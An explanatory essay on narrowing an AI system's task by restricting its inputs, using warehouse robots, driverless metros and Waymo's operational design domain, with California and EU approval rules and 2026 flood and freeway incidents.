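# Restricting an AI system's inputs to keep its task narrow

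## What it means to restrict an AI system's inputs

Restricting an AI system's inputs means controlling which data or situations can reach the system, without changing the system itself. People do this because a system built for a narrow task tends to fail on inputs unlike those used to build and test it, often with no outward sign.

Amazon's warehouses are a large working example of restricted inputs. The company delivered its millionth robot, counting all types, in June 2025. Some of its robots are flat, wheeled machines that drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to workers, who pick out the ordered items. One of these, Hercules, finds its position with a camera that reads a grid of coded markers on the floor. Amazon confines Hercules, and a stronger model named Titan, to areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Neither robot would be much use on a street, which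 has no such markers, but their task doesn't require them to work there.

### Terms and symbols

Let x be one input, which is everything the system receives at one moment, such as a camera image together with a speed reading, or the text of one request. The input distribution, P(x), is how often each kind of input reaches the system. Distribution shift is a difference between P(x) in use and P₀(x), the distribution of the inputs that the developers used to build and test the system.

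An admission rule g(x) decides which inputs the system may handle. It takes the value 1 for an input that may pass and 0 for one that may not. With the rule in place, the system receives

P(x | g = 1) = P(x) · g(x) / P(g = 1),

which is the old distribution with the refused inputs cut away and the remaining frequencies scaled up until they sum to one. The denominator, P(g = 1), is the coverage: the share of all requests or situations that the rule lets through.

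Suppose, as an invented example, that a system receives 1,000 requests a day. It fails on 1 per cent of the 900 that resemble the test data and on 30 per cent of the 100 that are unfamiliar, which gives 9 + 30 = 39 failures, a rate of 3.9 per cent. A rule that refuses exactly the unfamiliar requests lowers the failure rate to 1 per cent of the requests handled, at a coverage of 0.9. If 300 of the 1,000 requests later become unfamiliar, the unrestricted system fails on 7 + 90 = 97 of them all, or 9.7 per cent. The restricted system still fails on 1 per cent of what it handles, but its coverage drops to 0.7. The shift makes the restricted system less useful rather than less reliable, and lost usefulness is easier to notice because someone can count refusals as they happen.

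This depends on two assumptions in the example. The first is that the rule can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If it lets through 20 of the original 100 unfamiliar requests, they add 6 failures, and the failure rate among admitted requests rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. The second is that the mix of admitted inputs stays the same. A rule controls which inputs are allowed but not how often each kind arrives, so a difficult but permitted kind of request can become common and raise the failure rate without breaking the rule.

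### Three responses to unfamiliar inputs

An operator who expects unfamiliar inputs can build a more general model, continually retrain the existing one, or restrict which inputs reach the model. In practice, operators combine these approaches.

Amazon has also tried the more general model. Its robot Proteus, introduced in 2022, uses sensors and a stored map to choose its own path, and stops when a person or object comes too close. It doesn't need floor stickers or fences, but Amazon employs "floor monitors" to clear stray objects and spilled liquid out of its way, and technicians to clean its cameras as part of a 13-week maintenance routine. Its working area is also still small. According to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*, the current Proteus moves carts in the dock areas of 25 American centres. An upgraded version can work throughout a warehouse, but Engadget's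 *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* describes it as still in laboratory pilots, with use in Europe planned for the first half of 2027. Proteus can handle a wider range of inputs, but people still have to maintain its surroundings. The wider range also makes testing harder, because it is more difficult to list the possible inputs and find out where the model fails.

Continual retraining means collecting inputs from use, labeling them with correct answers, and training the model again. Its weakness is that the system has to handle the first examples of anything new before its developers can train it on them. This delay is tolerable for a forecast of tomorrow's sales, where errors do little harm and the right answer arrives within a day, but much less tolerable for a vehicle whose first error may kill someone. Every retrained version also needs fresh tests, since training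 on new material can worsen performance on old material.

Restricting an AI system's inputs leaves the model unchanged, but the operator must build the boundary, check that it holds, find another way to handle the inputs it excludes, and deal with unusual events within it. A separate question is whether narrow inputs keep the system itself narrow, or whether it could still become a learned optimizer, a trained model that searches among options for those that score well on some internal objective.

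### Floridi's envelopes

In *Enveloping the World*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "enveloping" to mean building a machine's surroundings so that its limited abilities suffice. He took the term from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box that cleans dishes with water and heat, rather than a robot that stands at a sink and handles plates as a person does. The box is the machine's envelope, and almost nothing can happen inside it that the machine was not made for.

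A person still scrapes the plates, loads them into the dishwasher, and keeps out the wooden spoons and good knives. That person applies the admission rule, and the dishwasher cannot check whether it was followed.

Floridi's envelopes can also add inputs, which an admission rule alone cannot do. A fence removes people and vehicles from P(x) and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Floor markers add inputs that an ordinary building would never produce, so the system can read a code instead of solving the harder problem of recognising a place. Floridi saw this practice spreading well beyond factories through sensors, radio tags and machine-readable records, and he asked whether people would end up adjusting to their machines because nothing else would work.

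The case for enveloping reflects a view about AI itself. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, distinguished trying to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, which he thought astoundingly successful, from trying to produce intelligence, which he called a "dismal disappointment". General-purpose models have since made the second judgement look dated, but the case for enveloping doesn't depend on it. Even a very capable system has inputs on which nobody has tested it, and an operator may still prefer to keep those inputs away from it.

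### Robbins on what one must know first

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, took the idea of envelopes, which Floridi had used to explain when machines succeed, and used it to say when they are acceptable. He argued against the demand that algorithms explain their decisions. A program that classifies moles as malignant or benign may work well because it does not rely on reasons a dermatologist could put into words, and forcing it to give such reasons could make it worse. Robbins proposed leaving the inner workings opaque and constraining what surrounds them, which requires knowing five things.

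| What one must know | What it means | Robbins's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the developers trained the system | Skin-cancer classifiers trained mostly on fair skin do poorly on darker skin |
| Boundaries | The physical or virtual limits on the situations that can arise | A robot vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of a home; a robot guiding a blind person outdoors has no comparable limit |
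| Inputs | The combined data from all sensors and feeds | A mole classifier takes one picture of a mole; a driverless car combines many sensors |
| Functions | The job for which people use the system | A driverless car is for getting from one point to another |
| Outputs | Everything the system is able to do | The same car's outputs are each turn, swerve, acceleration and application of the brakes |

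The items in the list correspond fairly closely to the symbols. The training data determine much of P₀(x), the choice of sensors determines what x is, and the boundaries limit which values of x can occur. The system's functions determine which results count as failures, and its outputs determine how bad a failure can be.

An AI system's inputs need little restriction when its outputs are harmless. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can only produce legal moves. Robbins remarks that even if it were fed surveillance video from all over the world, it would still produce a harmless move, though probably a poor one. A driverless car, by contrast, has endlessly varied inputs and outputs that can kill.

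Robbins's best worked case is a program that checks emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest and returns only "true" or "false". There are four possible outcomes, few enough for anyone to go through. A correct alarm may save a life, a false alarm may waste an ambulance, and a correct "false" changes nothing. If the program misses a real cardiac arrest, Robbins argues, the caller is no worse off than without it. But this holds only if the call handler listens just as carefully when the program is running. A handler who has come to trust the program may listen less carefully, and knowing the five things about a machine does not tell you how people will behave around it.

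It can also be difficult to decide what counts as the machine. A driverless car contains many algorithms, some of them narrow. One might take a picture of the cabin and return the number of passengers. Each algorithm could pass Robbins's test while the car as a whole failed it. Robbins answers that both the components and the car need an envelope. The carmaker is the user of the components and must know their properties, while the passenger is the user of the car. In practice, this means an admission rule should define x at the level where the harm occurs.

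Robbins concluded that using a machine is unethical if nobody knows enough about it to envelop it, or if the envelope would cost too much. He put driverless cars in the second group. A full envelope for them would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road and require every sign to emit a signal, and he granted that such an envelope might itself be objectionable. But he was criticizing a car that its owner could switch to automatic driving more or less anywhere. An operator can instead make the envelope affordable by confining its cars to approved roads and weather, as a driverless taxi company does.

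He acknowledged that an enveloped machine may do its job badly, or do a job that nobody should give it. He was less careful about general AI, which he described as "not even on the horizon". His requirement would exclude it, but systems that accept almost any text or image are now in ordinary use, and their inputs, functions and outputs are very hard to specify.

### Warehouse floors

The Amazon robots descend from those of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, who all worked with Kiva at the time, explained in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008) why the company could sell hundreds of robots to one customer while robots for search and rescue or for clearing landmines remained far from affordable. Kiva's robots worked in a "controlled, known environment", which simplified the design enough to make it practical.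 Each robot could be simple, and Xconomy's *Kiva's Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide* (2008) described them as having "very little intelligence and no initiative".

The floor is a grid, with shelving in the middle and human workers at stations around the edge. *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011) describes how a robot estimates its position from its own movement and corrects the estimate with cameras that look for the markers. Amazon Robotics later described this arrangement mathematically in *DeepFleet* (2025), which presents models that predict the movement of whole fleets. The floor is represented as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of places where a robot can be and E is the set of permitted moves between them. Four quantities describe a robot at any moment: its position, heading, goal and load. The robot can only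 drive forward some number of places, rotate by a quarter or half turn, load or unload, or wait.

The construction therefore rules out most of what makes driving hard. There are no kerbs, traffic signs, weather or unmapped side streets. Passers-by stay behind a fence, and the planning software cannot choose a move outside E.

Even in a closed world with a short list of possible events, combinations of those events can be hard to predict. Tasks arrive at irregular times, obstacles occasionally appear, and hundreds of robots get in one another's way, causing congestion and deadlocks. Amazon Robotics tested its models on seven days of data from seven floors, withheld from training, and had each model predict 60 seconds ahead. The model that predicted positions most accurately, trained on about 5 million robot-hours, was off by an average of 8.68 metres, even after the predicted and actual paths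 were aligned in time. It was much better at estimating the share of time lost to congestion, with an error of 3.4 per cent, compared with 187 per cent for a model that treated the floor as an image.

Fortune (2019) followed a worker whose job was to enter the robots' cage to pick up a dropped toy or clear a traffic jam. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change course. Amazon describes a vest that does the same by marking out an access path around its wearer. Both are examples of enveloping. The fence is there to exclude inputs such as a person on foot, and the belt or vest lets the system treat that person as a temporarily closed patch of floor, which it can handle easily. Kiva's staff had done something similar when an electrician needed to bring a large cherry picker onto a customer's floor. They blocked off an area in the software, and the robots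 drove around it while orders continued to go out.

The designers did not rely entirely on the fence. Kiva put obstacle sensors at both ends of each robot, and Hercules has a forward-facing camera to distinguish people from shelves and other robots. Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if the fence were perfect.

Wurman and colleagues reported that at one warehouse of the office-supply company Staples, the Kiva floor routinely handled half of each day's output, and its workers filled orders more than twice as fast as those on the old conveyor system. These figures come from the system's seller, and the other half may have stayed outside because the floor lacked capacity, not because the work was unsuitable. Even if the restricted floor could handle only half the work, doing that half twice as fast would make it worth having.

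### Driverless metros

A driverless metro operates in an even simpler environment. The train cannot steer, it runs on its own track, and the signalling keeps it apart from other trains. On the most automated lines, software starts and stops the train and operates its doors with no staff on board. The main remaining uncertainty is whether a person is on the track.

Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors* reports an average of one track intrusion per million passenger journeys across its member metros. At that rate, a network carrying three million passengers a day would have about three intrusions daily. Among the metros that responded, an average of 65 per cent of intrusions were intentional, and better warnings would probably do little to prevent many of these.

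Engineers can protect people from being hit on the track through detection or prevention, which the National Academies' *Manual to Improve Rail Transit Safety at Platform/Vehicle and Platform/Guideway Interfaces* lists separately. Detection uses cameras, lasers, infrared beams or pressure plates to find someone who is already on the track. Prevention uses fixed fences or platform screen doors, which form a barrier along the platform edge and open when a train is in place. With detection alone, a person on the track remains a possible input, and the system must recognise the person and stop the train in time, every time. Platform doors make that input rare, at least at stations, so the software's ability to handle it matters much less.

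Some hazards remain even with platform doors. Railway Pro's *Driverless Trains and the Platform Safety Challenge* mentions falls while boarding, objects caught in train doors, and trespass by people, animals or vehicles at level crossings, bridges and tunnels, where platform doors don't help.

A barrier can also create a hazard. The OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) records that in January 2022 a passenger on Line 15 of the Shanghai metro died after a platform screen door trapped her and a driverless train struck her. The entry is machine-written and is poor evidence about the cause, but the event itself illustrates the hazard. Platform doors create a space between the door and the train where a person can be trapped. The doors also prevent many intrusions, so one death does not show that they do more harm than good, but it does show that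 whoever builds a barrier must list the events the barrier itself makes possible.

A metro that knows which restriction it wants may still be unable to afford it. Community of Metros reports that 70 per cent of its members have few platform doors or none, because of the cost, the complicated installation and the design of existing stations. For many of them, installing doors would displace other critical work.

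### What a rule can restrict

An admission rule can test three main things: where and when the situation occurs, who sent the input, and what form the input takes. The warehouse restricts all three. The fence limits where the robots interact with their surroundings. The robots take tasks only from one central coordinator. The floor markers and the short list of permitted moves fix the form of the robots' exchanges with the building.

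Rules about place and time suit machines that move. For driverless cars, such a rule is called an operational design domain, which states the conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that the driving system was designed for. These rules are easy to express on a map or a clock, but they don't limit what happens at the permitted place and time, so a car on an approved road could still encounter a fallen tree.

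When inputs arrive as messages, the sender is often easier to check than the content. A mail server can check whether a message comes from the internet domain it names without understanding the text. But an honest sender can pass on something strange or harmful, and a criminal can register a domain and prove ownership of it.

A rule about form admits only inputs of a fixed shape, such as a choice from a menu, a number within a range, or an image with at least a certain sharpness. This type of rule makes the software most like the dishwasher, because a narrow enough form leaves very few distinct cases to handle. Such a rule also puts the most work on users, who have to fit what they want into the permitted shape and may pick the nearest option when none is right.

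## Writing down where and when a driverless car may operate

A company that runs driverless taxis writes down its admission rule as an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. At level 3, the software drives but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, nobody has to be ready as long as the car stays inside its ODD, and at level 5 the software can drive anywhere. Driverless taxis are level 4, so the claim that they need no driver depends on how well the company describes the ODD.

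### Definitions and a taxonomy

SAE defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is specifically designed to function. These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the term in almost the same words.

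Until April 2026, California had its own definition of the operational design domain (ODD), in section 227.02(j) of Title 13 of the state's code of regulations. The definition covered geographic area, roadway type, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and "other domain constraints". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since replaced it, after announcing in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that it was aligning its definitions with SAE's. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7, which covers testing, now defines the ODD in section 227.02(mm). Older citations to 227.02(j) now lead to the definition of "avoidance area", a place that emergency officials have told driverless cars to leave or avoid.

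The new Californian definition also omits SAE's word "geographical". The omission looks accidental, since the list of examples is open-ended and the DMV treats the area of operation as part of the domain elsewhere in its rules. The old wording was arguably more useful to applicants because it worked as a checklist.

All these definitions concern what a system is designed for, not what it can do. An ODD is a manufacturer's claim that somebody has to test. Like any admission rule, it fixes g(x) but not P(x).

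ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, provides a hierarchical taxonomy for writing an ODD. The top level has three groups: scenery (roads and other fixed surroundings), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (things that move, chiefly other traffic). Each group divides into narrower attributes. A writer who works through the taxonomy has to decide about every branch, including those they would not otherwise have thought of.

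### Waymo's statement for California

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* describes the domain that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025 for two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. In August 2026, the state approved carrying paying passengers throughout that domain. The statement's headings still follow the old Californian checklist.

Waymo's entry for roadway type includes every kind of road that ride-hailing or deliveries can use: freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. Its entries for speed range and time of day include all speed limits and all hours, so these three entries add no limits beyond those set by the map.

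The weather entry includes all rain, fog and "other conditions", except that Waymo will not "at this time" allow driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway. The exception applies only to driverless operation, so a car with a trained driver may continue. It also covers only accumulation, so falling snow that melts on contact is still within the domain. The entry sets no threshold for "widespread", but a single icy bridge is presumably within the domain as well.

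The last fixed entry is a map, the only entry in which Waymo lists what is permitted and excludes everything else. A street that nobody considered is therefore excluded by default. The other entries take the form "all, except", so a kind of weather or road that nobody considered is permitted by default. Waymo has no entry for the behaviour of other traffic, the third of the ISO groups.

Waymo also reserves the right to change its "operating parameters" for some or all of its cars. It may restrict them at certain times of day, around certain road features, in certain weather or in parts of the map. There are therefore two boundaries. Let D be the set of situations that the DMV has approved, and Oₜ the set that Waymo allows at time t. Oₜ must lie within D, and the rule that actually governs a car is

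gₜ(x) = 1 if x is in Oₜ, and 0 otherwise.

Waymo can shrink Oₜ before a storm and enlarge it again afterwards, up to the edge of D, without asking anyone. This is sensible, because a permit office could not react within the hour, but it leaves the public document giving only an upper limit. Coverage depends on Oₜ, not D, so a reader cannot tell from the document whether the cars will drive in fog on a given night. Anyone judging such a restriction should ask the operator for a dated record of its parameters as well as the approved statement.

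Waymo says its cars are designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if they encounter conditions outside the parameters in force. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state in which the car waits when it cannot continue a trip.

### Getting a domain approved in California

The California DMV adopted its present rules in April 2026, after it had approved Waymo's current domain, so they apply to Waymo's next expansion. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages, in which a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for deployment. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

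The details of the application are in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8, which covers deployment. The manufacturer must:

- certify that it has driven the required autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain";
- identify the domain, and certify that the vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it;
- name the conditions in which the cars cannot operate reliably, and explain how the system identifies bad weather that should make it stop;
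- describe what the car does when it finds itself outside the domain;
- submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the testing satisfies the department that there is no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

The mileage requirement is a weak check on rare conditions. If a condition is present on one mile in 10,000, then 50,000 miles of representative driving will include about five miles of it, and five uneventful miles prove very little. For heavy trucks, the DMV asks for testing throughout the domain "and in all conditions" in which the system is meant to operate. The rule for cars omits "and in all conditions", which gives a company more room to satisfy it with miles that cover the map well but include too little variety in weather, although the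 phrase is arguably redundant because a domain consists of conditions. The department has to rely on the safety case and its power to ask for more information to assess conditions that the testing missed.

An approved manufacturer must file an amended application and wait for approval before it changes the SAE level, adds a road type, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enters a new area, removes a restricted condition, adds a vehicle model, or changes the approved days or hours. The amendment normally requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Waymo's permit already includes every road type, speed limit and hour, so it is most likely to need approval for new areas, new vehicles and removing the snow and ice exception. A company therefore has a reason to define its domain broadly from the start, because anything inside it needs no further application.

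The DMV can also shrink a domain by further limiting the area, the road types or the permitted weather. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect immediately. The DMV lifts the restriction once the manufacturer has shown that it has dealt with the cause.

The California DMV at first proposed that makers of driverless trucks describe their operating domain by submitting every route and local road. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the proposal because such a list would be burdensome to maintain as operations grew. It kept a general rule that bars these trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless they are on a direct route between places such as freight depots.

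A taxi company needs a second approval. The DMV decides whether its cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers for rides. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026, 266 days after the DMV approved the larger domain. Waymo took 68 of those days to file.

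San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Huneycutt replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV and outside the scope of the review. The agency also objected that local governments have no authority over where the cars operate. Under the DMV's rules, a manufacturer must notify local authorities of the domain, the roads and the hours, but it doesn't need their consent. This is unfortunate, because a transit agency probably knows better than anyone which junctions a stopped car should never block.

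### Approval in the European Union

In the EU the domain is part of type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before manufacturers can sell it. The approval applies to the vehicle type and its driving system, regardless of who later runs the taxi service. The European Commission's original regulation covered only vehicles for a predefined area, vehicles for a predefined route with fixed start and end points, and automated parking in predefined facilities, so every approved system was restricted to particular places. In March 2026 the Commission reworded the parking case to refer to an ODD instead of predefined facilities.

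The manufacturer chooses the conditions and boundaries, but the driving system must be able to recognise them. The European Commission lists rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. The system must detect when a condition no longer holds, anticipate leaving the domain, and stop in a minimal risk condition at the boundary.

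*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives non-binding guidance on how this works. The manufacturer must justify its choice of domain and show that the system complies in every location included. The authority must conduct or witness some physical tests, but it mostly checks the manufacturer's evidence and need not repeat the tests in each country. To add a location, the manufacturer must have the type approval amended, possibly after further tests. Once the approval covers a location, nobody should need to verify the driving system there again. National or local authorities may still ask a taxi operator to show that its service as a whole is safe, though they should not duplicate the EU's requirements.

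The EU also caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type approved under the small-series scheme, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. The EU plans to lift this cap first for automated parking.

In Europe, where Waymo wants to open a Munich service by late 2027, weather limits are a term of a driverless car's approval. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* contrasts these limits, which it describes as "not a company judgement call", with Denver, which averages about 56 inches of snow a year and where Waymo opened without saying whether its cars would drive in it. The contrast is weaker for California, where Waymo's permit excludes snow and ice and the company would need the DMV's approval to remove that exception. European manufacturers also exercise judgement, since they propose the limits. The firmer difference is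 that the EU makes recognising the listed conditions a technical requirement of the vehicle.

### What makes an attribute usable as a boundary

An attribute can serve as a boundary if the car or its operator can observe it in time, someone can forecast it, and it varies with the hazard.

"In time" has a physical meaning. A car travelling at speed v, which takes a time τ to react and then brakes at a rate a, needs a distance of

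d = vτ + v²/2a

to stop. Under the EU rules a car making a planned safety stop should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of one second, it needs about 36 metres from 30 miles per hour and about 135 metres from 65. A condition that the sensors detect 80 metres ahead can therefore serve as a boundary on a city street but not on a freeway. The car could brake harder, but by then it is dealing with an emergency.

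Forecasting matters because a car that always stays within its operating limits may still have to stop somewhere awkward with a passenger on board if conditions change during the trip. If the operator knows two hours ahead that conditions will exceed the limits, it can choose not to start the trip. The operator always knows when night will fall and can usually forecast snow some hours ahead, but it can't predict a crash.

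The third test is the easiest to neglect, because the attributes that are simplest to write down are often poor guides to danger. Suppose it rains during 10 per cent of hours and a road floods in one rainy hour out of a hundred. A ban on driving in rain would remove 10 per cent of the service to avoid a hazard present 0.1 per cent of the time. It would also allow driving on a road that floods after the rain has stopped. Similarly, a ban on night driving is easy to enforce with a clock, but an empty street at 3 a.m. may be safer than the same street when school ends.

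A limit based on snow and ice does well on the second and third tests. If ice reduces the available braking to 1 metre per second squared, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 103 metres to stop instead of 36. Whether the conditions are "widespread", as Waymo puts it, is harder to observe because one car sees only the road in front of it. The operator has to combine forecasts with reports from many cars, so this limit is more for the control room to apply than for the car. A map boundary does well on the first two tests, since the car tracks its own position and the edge does not move overnight. It matches the hazard only as far as the company has tested the streets inside it and kept up with changes to them.

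### Five situations

The table uses Waymo's statement to classify five situations, assuming that each occurs inside the map and that Waymo has not tightened its parameters that day.

| Situation | Under Waymo's statement | Observable in time? | Forecastable? | Tracks the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Inside | Yes, as falling visibility | Partly | Yes, though slowing down helps |
| Widespread ice | Outside, if driverless | Partly by the car, better by the operator | Usually | Yes |
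| Flooded fast road | Inside | Often too late, since depth is hard to see | Partly, from flood warnings | Yes |
| Coned-off freeway lanes | Inside | Usually | Planned works only | Loosely, as many closures are easy |
| Police slowing traffic | Inside | Sometimes late | No | Loosely |

Only the ice is outside the permitted operating conditions. Waymo includes all fog, and there is a fair argument for this, since a car can slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. With 50 metres of visibility, the formula gives a speed of about 37 miles per hour. Slowing down addresses the car's own braking, but a driver behind who hasn't slowed down could still hit it.

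The flooded road is inside the domain only because Waymo's statement doesn't mention floods, and an "all, except" rule includes whatever it doesn't exclude. Waymo includes all rain, all speed limits and "other conditions", and standing water is neither snow nor ice. The coned-off lanes are inside because freeways are, and the police operation is inside because Waymo sets no limit on traffic. The European Commission lists road works and law enforcement officers among the events that a driving system may have to detect and respond to within its domain, so a European manufacturer would normally have to handle both too.

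A broad domain still includes most rare events. An admission rule can change the probability of any set of inputs by at most 1 − P(g = 1), the share of inputs it refuses. If the weather exception removes 0.1 per cent of the situations on a Californian map, the probability of any kind of situation changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing those situations may still be well worth it if they are very dangerous. But the evidence that a car can cope with floods, cones and police has to come from tests or from the parameters in force on the day, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with floods and on freeways.

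A company could exclude more of these events from the permitted operating conditions by adding narrower entries. "No driverless trips on fast roads under an official flood warning" is easy to check in advance, although it would miss flooding from a blocked drain. For planned lane closures, the company could exclude any stretch of freeway on the road authority's list of works and accept some unnecessary detours. No similar entry would work for police slowing traffic, because nobody announces it and the first sign may be the brake lights ahead. The company would have to either keep the cars off freeways altogether or rely on the software.

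## Enforcing the boundary while the car is moving

A driverless taxi company can enforce its operational design domain at five points. The route planner can leave a road out, the control room can limit the whole fleet before bad weather arrives, the car's sensors can detect that conditions have changed, a remote worker can help, and the car can stop. Each measure leaves less time and fewer options than the one before.

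These measures can fail together, because a single storm can flood a road, hide its lane markings and trigger requests for help from hundreds of cars in the same half hour. Suppose each of the first four measures misses 10 per cent of dangerous situations. Only one situation in 10,000 would get past all four if they failed independently, but as many as 10 per cent could if they tended to fail together. An operator should therefore check for shared causes before multiplying the figures.

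When a car gets into trouble, the right repair depends on the cause. If the condition that caused the trouble was outside the declared domain, enforcement failed. If it was inside the domain and the car detected it but responded badly, the driving software needs work. If the car never detected it, the fault is in the sensors, the maps or the recognition software. Most of Waymo's problems in 2025 and 2026 occurred inside its domain.

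### Route planning inside the geofence

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the software prevents the vehicle from crossing. When the planner searches for a route, it considers only road segments that are inside the approved area and that the operator hasn't closed at that time. No other segment can be part of the route, however well the car could drive on it.

This protects only against hazards the operator knows about. The California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that they have a process for continually updating their maps as roads change, using reliable public information where appropriate. Even a current map may be too coarse, since roadworks often close one lane and leave the rest of the segment open.

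Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs they had not recognised and into freeway construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo described the events in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo already ran its service on Phoenix freeways, so the closures were inside its domain. The closures were also planned, so a planner told about them before the cars set off could have routed around them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures".

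A road can also close after a vehicle has set off. The California DMV has rules for when this happens to driverless trucks, which may use only specified routes. If a truck has to take a detour, a remote worker must follow the directions of the emergency or traffic staff at the scene. If the detour conflicts with the truck's height, length or weight limits, the manufacturer must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can use the road. Staff may choose an alternative route only when safety requires the truck to keep moving.

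### Emergency exclusion zones

Since July 2026, California DMV rules have also let emergency officials close areas to driverless cars. An official can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes of receiving the message. The restriction lasts as long as the official specifies.

The two-minute deadline is for sending the instruction, not for clearing the area, and a car at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in that time. The zone is therefore useful for a large fire or a gas leak lasting hours, but of little use when police begin to slow traffic just ahead of a car. A fixed area on a map also poorly describes a hazard that moves along a road.

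The official must arrange access beforehand. Once an official gives notice that they want to use the system, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. An official who gave notice on 1 July might have waited until mid-August, well after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions traffic disruptions during the fireworks among Waymo's software troubles in the city.

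An order to leave also works only if the cars can drive out. In a power cut, every route out may pass through junctions where the traffic lights aren't working. Keeping more cars from entering is easier than getting cars out, and may be all the zone can do.

### Limits set from forecasts

An operator that expects bad weather can limit the whole fleet by closing certain roads, ending service at certain hours, or pausing it completely. To avoid stranding anyone, it must stop accepting trips early enough for a car to finish the longest trip and then reach a safe parking place. If the trip takes 40 minutes and parking takes 15, the operator must stop at least 55 minutes before the weather arrives. Flash floods may give less warning, so the operator also needs a way to call in cars that are already carrying passengers.

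Waymo was using forecasts in this way before the floods of 2026. According to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, the company paused its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning issued early that morning, and later resumed it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

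The flood was inside the domain, and the car mishandled it. Waymo responded by excluding "additional operating conditions", which implies that it had permitted them until then. The car's sensors had worked. Slowing down helps much less in a flood than in fog, because the danger in a flood comes mainly from the depth and movement of the water.

Waymo introduced the new limits on the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. A recall of this kind is a formal admission of a safety defect with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns all the cars, so it can carry out the recall without collecting them. The company said it had found "an area of improvement" in how its cars dealt with flooded lanes on faster roads and was working on more software safeguards,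 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. On 11 May the regulator's acknowledgement, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

The interim remedy was therefore a tighter admission rule, which flooding in Atlanta tested a month later. On 20 May a Waymo car drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Videos from the same period of heavy rain showed another car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. AccuWeather's account doesn't establish whether Waymo's limits covered those streets at the time. If they did, the company failed to enforce them. The other possibility is that the limits covered only faster roads. The flooded city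 streets would then still have been inside the domain, and the cars would have either mishandled the water or misjudged its depth.

I find the second explanation more plausible, but both point to the same difficulty. A forecast gives the likely rainfall over an area, but whether a street floods depends on its slope and the state of its drains, so a limit based on one incident can easily fail to cover another.

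Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin because of the recent flooding and forecasts of more rain. Some of the suspensions ended within days. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitored forecasts, alerts and live weather. It also said it was refining its operations in heavy rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur.

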